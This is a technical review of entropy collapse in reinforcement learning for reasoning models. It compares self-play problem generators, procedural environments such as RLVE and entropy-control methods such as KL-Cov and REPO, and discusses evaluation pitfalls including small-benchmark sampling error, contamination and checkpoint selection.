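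In one study, entropy stayed higher in the smaller model when the researchers stopped training it to propose problems. They suggest that training the same model as both proposer and solver puts twice as much pressure on it. But stopping the proposer's training may not improve results. When Zhao and colleagues did so with the general Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy fell from 46.8% to 45.4%.

The way Absolute Zero calculates advantages may also contribute to the collapse. Unlike GRPO, Absolute Zero compares each attempt with the average for its type of task, so even a problem that the policy always solves affects the update. If the solver gets 60% of deduction tasks right, a correct answer to a trivial deduction task still gets an advantage of +0.82. Training can therefore keep reinforcing solutions to tasks the model has already mastered.

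Chae and colleagues also found that entropy was consistently higher when the model wrote tasks than when it solved them. This is unsurprising, since there are many programs to write but usually only one correct output to predict. Averaging entropy over both roles can therefore make the solver look more exploratory than it is.

On two coding benchmarks and AIME, the self-play models had higher Pass@k than their base models at small k and lower Pass@k at large k, though the difference at large k was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues take this as a sign that self-play preserves the base model's abilities better than ordinary RLVR, possibly because its training problems are more varied. But a test with few problems can easily miss a real loss. The Pass@k curves also compare the self-play models only with their base models, so the comparison with RLVR relies on other experiments.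 Training the same coding models with ordinary RLVR for the same number of steps would be a fairer comparison.

They also argue that self-play cannot give a model solutions to which its base model assigns zero probability. Taken literally, this rules out very little, because softmax gives every token some probability. In practice, the limit applies to solutions so rare that training never samples them. New problems could still help with these if an easier problem teaches a step that the model can reuse in a harder one.

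Aiming for a particular difficulty didn't prevent the collapse either. Chae and colleagues replaced Absolute Zero's proposer reward with R-Zero's formula, which peaks at a 50% success rate. The change had little effect on entropy, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%.

### How a problem writer loses variety

A model that writes problems is also a policy, so it can narrow, as a solver can, towards the kinds of problem it already writes most often. R-Zero is particularly vulnerable to this because its Challenger always gets the same prompt, so all the variety must come from random sampling.

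Absolute Zero instead varies the prompt by including different earlier tasks. When Zhao and colleagues used a fixed prompt for deduction and abduction tasks, average accuracy fell from 38.4% to 33.1% in mathematics and from 55.2% to 54.4% in code. Leaving the proposer untrained had a smaller effect, with mathematics accuracy falling to 36.0%. They suggest that the earlier examples help the proposer cover more kinds of task.

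R-Zero relies on a repetition penalty. For every batch, a program compares the wording of the problems using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and groups similar ones. Each problem then loses reward equal to its group's share of the batch. If 32 problems in a batch of 128 are near-copies of each other, each loses 0.25, while a problem unlike any other loses less than 0.01.

Without the penalty, R-Zero's average accuracy in mathematics fell from 49.1% to 45.8%, barely above the 45.0% achieved with an untrained Challenger. Teaching the Challenger to write problems of the right difficulty therefore helped little unless something also kept the problems varied.

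But problems can differ in wording and still require the same reasoning. "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" and a question about how many ways a gardener can plant 360 bulbs in equal rows both require counting the divisors of 360. They share few words, so BLEU would score them as different. The penalty also applies only within a batch, so the Challenger can return to the same few topics in later rounds.

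*R-Diverse* (2026) calls these two failures the surface diversity illusion and the local diversity illusion. To address them, it measures diversity by the skills the Solver must use and compares problems across rounds as well as within them. It reports consistently better results than earlier self-play methods across several domains and model sizes. These results support its diagnosis, but higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the Solver kept more ways of solving each problem.

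Human-written problems are another possible source of variety. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on human-written problems, on R-Zero's problems, and on a mixture of the two. Average accuracy in mathematics was 50.6%, 49.9% and 51.0%, respectively. These differences are too small to mean much, since the score for three rounds of R-Zero varies from 49.1% to 49.9% across the paper's tables. Training with R-Zero first and then on the human-written problems worked better, scoring 2.35 points higher than training on human-written problems alone. R-Zero therefore seems more useful as preparation for human-written problems than as a replacement for them.

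Outside information may also help. *Dr. Zero* (2026) extends the proposer-solver design to search agents, which look up information to answer questions. It attributes the weakness of earlier methods on open-domain questions partly to a lack of diverse data, and reports that its agents match or outperform strong supervised ones. Search results could suggest topics that a proposer would rarely produce alone, but the comparison with supervised agents doesn't isolate the effect of those results. Researchers have also applied self-play to games and other agent tasks, according to *LongZero* (2026), which uses self-generated training data for reasoning over long texts.

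A narrow solver can in turn stop the proposer from learning. Absolute Zero gives the proposer no reward for a problem that the solver always solves or always fails. If every problem is like this, the proposer cannot tell which ones are useful. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* reports that a collapse in the solver's entropy can remove the proposer's training signal in this way. Its main run was much longer than those in earlier work, with over six billion generated tokens and more than 230 passes over the target problems.

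For long runs, the paper recommends a learning rule that keeps the solver from collapsing. It also adds a third role, the Guide, which judges whether a new problem would help with the target. The Guide could reject problems that are hard for irrelevant reasons, which can't be identified from a success rate. But it is the same language model as the problem writer, so it may share the writer's blind spots.

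### Programs that generate problems

A hand-written program can also generate new problems, and the range of problems it can produce does not shrink as the policy trains. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 such generators, each with an automatic checker, in subjects including algebra, geometry, graphs, logic and games. Adjustable settings control each problem's structure, presentation and difficulty, for example by changing the number of nodes in a graph to make a problem easier or harder.

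Training on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems raised the score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH from 48.5% to 58.2%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved only from 45.1% to 46.2%, so the benefit depends heavily on the starting model. Training on algorithmic tasks also improved Qwen's accuracy in other subjects, from 23.8% to 52.9% on algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% on geometry. Some of these gains may come from better formatting, since the training reward included a bonus for it.

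To test adaptive difficulty, Stojanovski and colleagues trained the Qwen model to spell words backwards. One run began with three-letter words and moved on to longer ones whenever performance exceeded 70% over 20 steps. The other used words of every length from the start. The model learned faster in the adaptive run and ended with better performance, even on the longest words. But this is one simple task whose difficulty depends almost entirely on length.

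In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a much larger scale, with 400 generators, which they call environments. In many of these, checking an answer is easier than finding it. The integration environment, for example, differentiates a function and gives the policy the result to integrate. It can then check the response just by differentiating it. Other environments have the policy sort lists, complete Sudoku grids or find paths through graphs, and some accept many different correct answers.

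Each RLVE environment has difficulty levels numbered from 0. In the sorting environment, a list has about 3 × 1.1^d numbers at level d, so level 0 has three numbers and level 20 has about 20. Once the policy has made at least 128 attempts at the highest unlocked level, RLVE checks its accuracy and unlocks the next level if at least 90% of the attempts were correct. Problems come from the four highest unlocked levels, and levels unlock separately in each environment.

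Zeng and colleagues compared this adaptive rule with fixed difficulty ranges by training Qwen2.5-7B-Base on sorting and multiplication. With only levels 0 and 1, the model eventually mastered every problem and training stalled. Ranges of 0 to 20 and 0 to 100 kept providing a learning signal, but fewer of their problems were useful. Adaptive difficulty kept the largest share of useful problems and led to better results on 50 other environments. On sorting and multiplication, it matched or beat the 0 to 20 range, even though the test problems came from that same range.

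The widest range is a weak baseline, at least for sorting, because most of its problems are far too difficult. A list has about 350 numbers at level 50 and about 41,000 at level 100. The comparison with levels 0 to 20 is fairer, but no single range suits every environment. When Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 environments at once, the highest level reached after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12. Adaptive difficulty again beat a fixed range of 0 to 20 for all four models. If a policy had reached only level 2 in an environment, 18 of the 21 levels in that range would be above that.

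Another experiment varied the number of environments while keeping the training setup the same. The smallest collection contained only multiplication. The next added division, sorting and a number game, and larger collections had 16 and 256 environments. Each increase improved accuracy on the 50 unseen environments for all four models. Multiplication alone can generate unlimited problems, so the benefit must have come from more kinds of problem.

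This is stronger evidence for variety than the small differences Jin and colleagues found between random and clustered subsets, but some test environments closely resemble training ones. For instance, the test set includes finding a minimum spanning tree, and the largest training collection includes counting such trees and finding a directed version. Larger collections may help partly because they are more likely to contain a problem similar to each test problem. The result shows that variety helps a policy on unfamiliar tasks, but it does not show that variety preserves several ways of solving the same task.

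RLVE also helped a model that had stopped improving on NVIDIA's mix of about 136,000 problems. Training on all 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours, while continuing with the original problems added 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU hours. A different team did the second run, so differences in training settings may account for part of the gap. When both runs started from OpenThinker3-1.5B and used identical settings, RLVE finished about two points ahead of training on the 103,000 mathematics problems in DeepMath-103K.

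These results provide little evidence about the range of problems the models can solve over many attempts, because five of the six benchmarks measure average accuracy and the sixth, a coding test, measures Pass@8. Training could also narrow that range. The policy has already reached 90% accuracy on all but the highest of the four difficulty levels in use. At that accuracy, only about 19% of groups of 16 rollouts are entirely correct and drop out of training. The remaining groups train the policy further on problems it can already solve, which Chen and colleagues found can reduce Pass@256. Comparing Pass@k with one, two and four active levels would show whether this happens with RLVE.

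A generator that never runs out of problems can also repeat them at low difficulty. In one environment, the policy receives an ordering of the numbers 1 to N and must count the later orderings that meet a certain condition. At level 0, N is 3, so there are only six different problems, compared with 5,040 at level 4. If the policy never advances in an environment like this, it may see the same few problems throughout training.

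Adding more environments takes a lot of work. Zeng and colleagues designed all 400 by hand after trying to get leading language models to create them. The models had trouble writing unambiguous instructions, generators that produced valid and varied problems, and checkers that could handle unexpected answers. They also often failed to find tasks, such as integration, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Newer models may do better, but they would still have to produce new kinds of task, not just more generators for familiar ones.

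## Comparison with direct entropy control, and limits of the evidence

New problems affect entropy only indirectly, by changing what the policy is trained on. Many researchers keep the problems fixed and control entropy through the learning rule. Their methods usually add a few lines of code and little computation, whereas SvS can need more than five times as many samples as ordinary RLVR. New problems justify the extra sampling only if they achieve something that direct entropy control does not.

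### Entropy bonuses

The traditional method adds an entropy bonus to the objective, so that training maximises

expected reward + α · H

where the coefficient α sets how much uncertainty is worth. Cui and colleagues tried four values. The two smallest, 0.0001 and 0.001, had little effect on entropy, and the largest, 0.01, made it explode. A value of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than their other baselines. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin and colleagues found a similarly narrow window at different values: 0.001 eased the collapse, while 0.002 made entropy climb continuously later in training.

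An adaptive entropy bonus adjusts its coefficient during training. In the version He and colleagues developed for Skywork Open Reasoner 1, the bonus applies only while entropy is below a target. The coefficient rises by a fixed amount after each step below the target and falls by the same amount after each step above it. Jin and colleagues set the target to the untrained model's entropy, 0.37. Entropy first dropped sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the target, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. Accuracy can therefore improve without a lasting loss of entropy.

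### Controlling individual tokens

A bonus encourages uncertainty everywhere, even in the middle of a calculation where only one digit is right. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov instead restrain the few tokens that reduce entropy most. Cui and colleagues give each token in a batch the score

(log π − mean log π) × (A − mean A)

which is large when a token is both likelier and better rewarded than average. Clip-Cov picks high-scoring tokens at random, two for every 10,000 tokens in the batch, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov takes the highest-scoring tokens and penalises changes in their probabilities. It affected two tokens in 1,000 for a 7-billion-parameter model and two in 10,000 for a 32-billion one. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was, in per cent:

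| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

With the larger model, KL-Cov leads GRPO by a substantial 6.4 points, though two-thirds of that lead comes from the two AIME contests. The printed averages do not quite match the unweighted means of the individual benchmark scores, which are 51.6 for KL-Cov and 45.2 for GRPO, but the gap is the same either way. With the smaller model, however, Clip-Cov's unweighted mean is slightly higher than KL-Cov's.

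Xu and colleagues designed on-policy entropy flow optimization (OPEFO) to balance the updates that raise entropy against those that lower it. The program estimates each token's effect on entropy, then multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ, where

λ = (total decrease − total increase) / (total decrease + total increase)

If parts of a batch would lower entropy by a total of 3 units and other parts would raise it by 1, λ is 0.5. This makes both totals 1.5, so they cancel. The program recalculates λ for every batch, and entropy stayed steady throughout training.

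Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, change the advantage itself. Their method, REPO, uses

adjusted advantage = A − β (log π − mean log π)

where the mean covers the options at that position. Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and both have an advantage of 1. With β = 0.1, their advantages become 0.98 and 1.20, so the rarer token gets more support. A controller doubles the strength of the adjustment when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above. A second method, ADAPO, makes Clip-Higher adaptive by moving the upper bound between 1.2 and 1.32. REPO outperformed GRPO and ADAPO outperformed DAPO, both on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*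 (2026) also adjusts the clipping bounds, but makes entropy follow a schedule, such as a rise followed by a fall, or oscillations that gradually die down.

### A strong baseline without entropy control

Xu and colleagues also ran GRPO with a single update per batch instead of eight. Entropy collapsed in both runs, so a comparison of the two with the entropy-control methods shows how much of the benefit depends on entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-Math-17K. The Pass@32 column is the mean of four benchmarks, and all scores are in per cent:

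| Training | Average accuracy, six benchmarks | Pass@32, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5 | 71.1 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1 | 72.7 |
| Entropy bonus, α = 0.01 | 47.8 | 66.6 |
| Clip-Higher | 49.8 | 70.7 |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7 | 72.4 |
| KL-Cov | 50.5 | 72.4 |
| OPEFO | 52.4 | 73.9 |

GRPO with one update nearly matched Clip-Cov and KL-Cov in accuracy and was level with them in Pass@32, although its entropy was close to zero. Most of those two methods' gains over ordinary GRPO could therefore be achieved without preserving entropy. However, the run used a learning rate 2.8 times higher, which may account for some of its success. The entropy bonus kept entropy high but had the lowest Pass@32 in the table.

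OPEFO still beat GRPO with one update by 2.3 points, so balancing entropy may help. But fixing λ at 0.001, its average during the OPEFO run, gave 49.8%, slightly below GRPO with one update. If balancing helps, the benefit must come from adjusting λ from batch to batch.

Jin and colleagues used the same starting model and training problems but found no gain in accuracy from Clip-Cov or KL-Cov. On their five mathematics benchmarks, Clip-Cov reached an Avg@64 of 45.0% and KL-Cov 43.5%, while ordinary GRPO scored between 44.1% and 45.0% with one, two or four updates per batch. Their batches contained 4,096 responses, whereas Xu and colleagues used batches of 256, each divided into eight updates of 32 responses. Updates that small are noisy and may have harmed training more, giving the entropy-control methods more room to help.

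Petrenko and colleagues also got their best AppWorld result with RLOO, using one update per batch and no explicit entropy control. Qwen3-32B, trained this way at a different numerical precision, completed 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones.

The precision matters because common training software rounds log-probabilities to the 16-bit bfloat16 format. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this makes the ratio of new to old probability look too large on average. Updates that raise a token's probability then reach the upper clipping bound too early, and those that lower it reach the lower bound too late, the reverse of Clip-Higher's effect. When they corrected the rounding and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, entropy in a DAPO run on AppWorld rose rapidly instead of collapsing. Some published collapses may therefore be partly numerical artefacts, though this cannot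 explain the one that Xu and colleagues saw without clipping.

### New problems and entropy control side by side

KL-Cov and SvS seem easy to compare, since both have results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the *DAPO* problems. The table gives average accuracy on a single attempt at AIME, in per cent, with the Clip-Higher baseline from each paper:

| Contest | Clip-Higher, KL-Cov paper | KL-Cov | Clip-Higher, SvS paper | SvS |
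|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 28.8 | 39.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.3 | 30.8 | 30.0 | 40.5 |

The two baselines use nearly the same learning rule, yet one scores about 7 points higher on AIME 2024 and the other almost 8 points higher on AIME 2025. Differences in setup therefore change scores by about as much as the effects under study. Cui and colleagues started from the base model and sampled AIME answers at a temperature of 0.6, while Liang and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version and sampled only from the most likely tokens. SvS also used far more samples per training step. Comparing each method's gain over its own baseline doesn't correct for these differences, because a weak baseline leaves more room for improvement.

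The SvS experiments show that new problems can improve results beyond one form of entropy control, Clip-Higher, which both SvS and its baseline used. It is harder to predict whether they would help as much with KL-Cov or OPEFO. To answer this for KL-Cov, one could run GRPO and KL-Cov, each with a fixed problem set and with SvS, using the same GPU hours for all four runs. If KL-Cov with the fixed set did as well as GRPO with SvS, most of the new problems' benefit would come from preserving entropy.

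*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test at equal compute, though only for the problems. A large model wrote coding problems inspired by existing code, then made each one harder or easier according to how often the same model could solve it with less reasoning. The researchers added 20,000 of these to 25,000 real problems and kept the training budget the same, so the policy saw each problem less often. Code accuracy improved for all three Llama and Qwen models they trained, and mathematics accuracy improved for two.

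The mixed set also beat 81,000 real problems on most coding measures at the same budget, so the number of problems does not explain its advantage. Synthetic problems seeded with random code worked better than those seeded with solutions to the real problems, which Sancaktar and colleagues attribute to greater variety. The fixed budget excludes the compute used to write the problems, which included 32 trial attempts at each version. Every run used a form of GRPO, so the experiment does not show whether entropy control would have achieved the same gain with less compute.

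Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either AIME-style mathematics or AppWorld, then on the other task, so that every problem in the second stage was new. Policies trained with GRPO had lost most of their entropy and learned poorly in the second stage. Those trained with DAPO and especially REPO learned much better, on average over three training seeds. New problems evidently do not restore exploration to a policy that has already collapsed. New problems and entropy control may therefore work best together, with entropy control keeping the policy able to learn from them.

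### How well entropy predicts accuracy

All these methods assume that higher entropy is useful. Jin and colleagues compared many changes to the learning rule in one setup, which gives a direct test. The table shows a selection, in order of final entropy, with scores in per cent:

| Training | Final entropy | Avg@64, mathematics | Pass@64, mathematics | Avg@64, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger advantage for uncertain tokens | 0.017 | 45.5 | 71.0 | 11.8 |
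| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 12.4 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 7.9 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 7.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 7.9 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 6.3 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 5.9 |
| Penalised tokens only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 3.6 |

Across all the interventions, final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88, while average accuracy in mathematics stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%. Pass@64 varied more and was lowest in the runs with almost no entropy, but it showed no clear trend above an entropy of about 0.1. This suggests that avoiding a complete collapse helps a policy solve a wider range of problems, but that raising entropy further adds little benefit.

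The relation also depends on the task. The rank correlation between entropy and Avg@64 was 0.63 for instruction following on IF-Eval and −0.89 for code on LiveCodeBench. On the five mathematics benchmarks, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.42. With Pass@64, the correlations were positive on all five mathematics benchmarks (0.13 to 0.59) and slightly negative for code and instruction following.

Although the policies had trained only on mathematics, the most collapsed ones improved most on code. This may be because a program usually fails if a single token is wrong. Jin and colleagues sampled from the full distribution at a temperature of 1, so a high-entropy policy would often have picked wrong tokens. The gap between collapsed and high-entropy policies might shrink at a lower temperature.

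Petrenko and colleagues found a more favourable pattern. Cumulative entropy, summed over the whole run, correlated positively with test accuracy, more strongly on AppWorld than on AIME. The two findings can both hold because they use different measures of entropy. If entropy starts at 0.3 and falls linearly to zero over 100 steps, the cumulative total is 15. If it falls to zero over 10 steps, the total is only 1.5. The final entropy is the same in both cases, but the first policy had far more opportunity to explore.

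Cumulative entropy has a weakness as evidence, though, because it can only grow during a run. Accuracy usually grows too, so later checkpoints tend to score higher on both even if neither affects the other. Comparing different algorithms after the same number of steps avoids this problem. In Petrenko and colleagues' curves, algorithms whose entropy collapsed early on AppWorld did end with much lower accuracy. Petrenko and colleagues suggest that the link is weaker on AIME because Qwen3's developers had already optimised the model for such problems, leaving less to discover.

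### Entropy explosion

Entropy can also rise so far that training stops making progress. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, call this "entropy explosion" and show a case with Qwen3-8B-Base. Clip-Higher prevented a collapse, but entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80. After step 100, it remained high and unstable while accuracy levelled off. Xu and colleagues saw a more extreme case with their entropy bonus, where entropy surged after about 400 steps and responses became much longer.

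Wu and colleagues traced most of the entropy growth to responses with negative advantages. Suppose that on a hard problem, the right answer and 39 wrong ones each have a probability of 1%, and the most likely wrong answer has the remaining 60%. If penalties reduce that answer to 50% and the other 40 share the difference equally, entropy rises from 2.15 to 2.54 nats. The right answer gains only 0.25 percentage points, so nearly all the added variety comes from other wrong answers.

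Lowering the upper clipping bound was not enough. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 32.3% with a bound of 1.20 and peaked at 40.6% with 1.26, but training still levelled off later. Wu and colleagues instead replaced the group's mean reward with a quantile when calculating advantages. With K = 0.4, only the right responses affect the update if they make up at most 60% of the group; otherwise, only the wrong ones do. In a group of eight with three right, each right response gets an advantage of +2.07 and the wrong ones get 0. With seven right, the one wrong response gets −3.02. The change stabilised entropy and raised Pass@1, while Pass@16 stayed about the same.

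### Varied wording and varied methods

Token entropy cannot distinguish a choice between two words from a choice between two methods. Suppose a policy writes a 200-token solution and chooses evenly between two synonyms, such as "so" and "hence", in 20 places. Its average entropy is 0.069 nats, and it can produce over a million different texts, all with the same method. A second policy chooses evenly between two methods at the first token and then writes each solution word for word. Its average entropy is only 0.0035 nats, even though it uses two methods instead of one.

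Jin and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.88 between entropy and the variety of word sequences in the responses. That measure would also favour the first policy. Wu and colleagues found that the uncertain tokens became more formulaic during training. Early on, these tokens included words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which can introduce a change of direction. By step 80, words such as "so" and "let" dominated.

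Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, propose counting only correct responses:

effective entropy = −Σ r(o) π(o) log π(o)

where r is 1 for a right response o and 0 for a wrong one. If a policy gives one right solution half the time and two wrong ones a quarter of the time each, its ordinary entropy is 1.04 nats. A policy that divides its probability evenly between two right solutions has only 0.69. Their effective entropies are 0.35 and 0.69, which reverses the order. The measure still mixes accuracy with variety, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, and it treats a reworded solution as a new one.

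Adding effective entropy to the GRPO objective raised average accuracy for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but Pass@32 results were mixed. In equal numbers of correct answers to MATH500 problems that both trained policies had solved, the policy trained with effective entropy used more distinct strategies. Matching the numbers is important because a policy with more correct answers has more chances to show a second strategy.

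*ROAM-GRPO* (Duan and Thomson, 2026) aims directly for variety in how the policy solves a problem. When the policy reliably solves a problem, the program gives it one of its own solutions and prompts it for a different approach. Another model checks whether the result is sound and distinct, and the policy then learns to reproduce it. Because the policy learns something new from a problem it can already solve, this approach lies between changing the problems and changing the learning rule.

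Claude Opus 5.5 sorted 16 attempts per problem from the trained models by method, ignoring differences in wording. On the hardest MATH problems, ROAM-GRPO used 0.25 more methods per problem than GRPO among correct answers and 0.84 more among all answers, so most of the added variety was in failed attempts. At step 6,000, ROAM-GRPO's Pass@1 was 55.5% and GRPO's was 69.7%. Their best Pass@16 scores during training were similar, at 89.8% for ROAM-GRPO and 91.0% for GRPO. Even a real increase in methods does not guarantee that the policy solves more problems.

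### Sampling error on small benchmarks

AIME accounts for much of the evidence about both new problems and entropy control. Each contest has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. If a model solves every problem either always or never, the standard error of a score near 50% is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091

or about 9 points, treating the 30 problems as a sample from all problems of that kind. Drawing 32 answers per problem doesn't reduce this, because the number of problems is still 30. The error is smaller when success rates lie between the two extremes, and would be only 1.6 points if every problem had a success rate of exactly 50%.

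Comparing two models on the same problems removes some of the chance variation. If one model solves three problems on a 30-problem AIME contest that the other fails, and fails one that the other solves, its lead is 6.7 points with a standard error of about 6.6, so it could easily be due to chance. KL-Cov's gains over GRPO on the two AIME contests add up to about nine problems out of 60, and SvS's gains in Pass@32 to about 12, which are harder to attribute to chance. Smaller differences deserve more caution, such as the 1.7 points between OPEFO and Clip-Cov in the six-benchmark average, which are equivalent to three AIME problems.

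### Memorised and guessed answers

A model's earlier training data may also have included the test problems. Jin and colleagues took precautions against this in the Qwen2.5 models, citing *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which attributes unreliable reinforcement learning results to contaminated data. If a model has memorised an answer, training can raise its score just by making the answer easier to retrieve. If Pass@k later falls, the model may have forgotten memorised answers rather than lost methods for solving the problems.

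AIME 2025 took place after the release of Qwen2.5, so it provides a partial check on whether the gains come from memorised contest problems. KL-Cov improved the 32-billion-parameter model by 14.6 points on AIME 2025 and 15.0 on AIME 2024. SvS's corresponding Pass@1 gains over its baseline were 10.5 points on both contests. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of either method's improvement.

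Newer models lack this safeguard. Petrenko and colleagues consider recent models heavily overfitted to mathematics benchmarks, and limited AIME responses to 4,096 tokens to make the task harder. Duan and Thomson chose a 2-billion-parameter model because larger ones seemed to have memorised several solutions to the available problems. A larger model could therefore appear to explore different methods when it is only recalling them.

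Guessing is a separate problem at high k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A policy that guessed uniformly at random would find the right answer 3% of the time in 32 attempts, 23% in 256 and 64% in 1,024. If it could narrow the answer to 50 candidates, it would find the right one in 32 attempts almost half the time. Guessing favours high-entropy policies, since a policy that repeats the same wrong answer gains nothing from further attempts.

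Yue and colleagues read solutions to hard GSM8K problems, and their findings suggest that guessing doesn't explain the base model's strength there. But their check doesn't rule out guessing on every AIME problem or with every later method. Using problems that require proofs, using code with thorough tests, or reviewing the reasoning behind rare correct answers would measure more reliably the range of problems a policy can solve.

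### Checkpoints, repeated runs and the choice of models

Choosing checkpoints by their test scores also inflates many reported results. Xu and colleagues saved a checkpoint every ten steps and reported the one with the highest average on the test benchmarks. If checkpoint scores varied independently around the same true accuracy with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 10 would be about 1.5 points too high and the best of 20 about 1.9. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real bias is probably smaller. It inflates scores for all methods but slightly favours those that train for longer before breaking down.

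A separate validation set avoids the bias from choosing checkpoints by their test scores, but good validation sets are scarce. Jin and colleagues chose checkpoints using AIME 2025 because it was less likely to be contaminated, so their scores on it are not an independent test.

Training is also random, and a large test set doesn't reduce that randomness. Only repeated runs can show how much the result depends on the seed. Petrenko and colleagues repeated their experiments with several seeds, and Sancaktar and colleagues used three in their main comparisons. Jin and colleagues report only one result per condition in their subset experiments.

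Most of the evidence comes from Qwen models and mathematics, and the choice of model can change even the direction of an effect. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCo*, trained three models on MATH with GRPO and with their own method, which gives less weight to responses the policy already produces often. Average Pass@64 on five benchmarks was, in per cent:

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | ReCo |
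|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.5 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.4 | 69.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.7 | 46.2 | 57.5 |

GRPO slightly raised Pass@64 for both Qwen models but lowered it by 13.5 points for Llama. ReCo's gain over GRPO was about three times as large for Llama as for the Qwen models, but the Llama model trained with ReCo still scored below its starting point. A method can therefore look much more effective on a model that ordinary training badly degrades. For the same reason, SvS's gains in Pass@32 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model do not predict how much a Llama model would gain.
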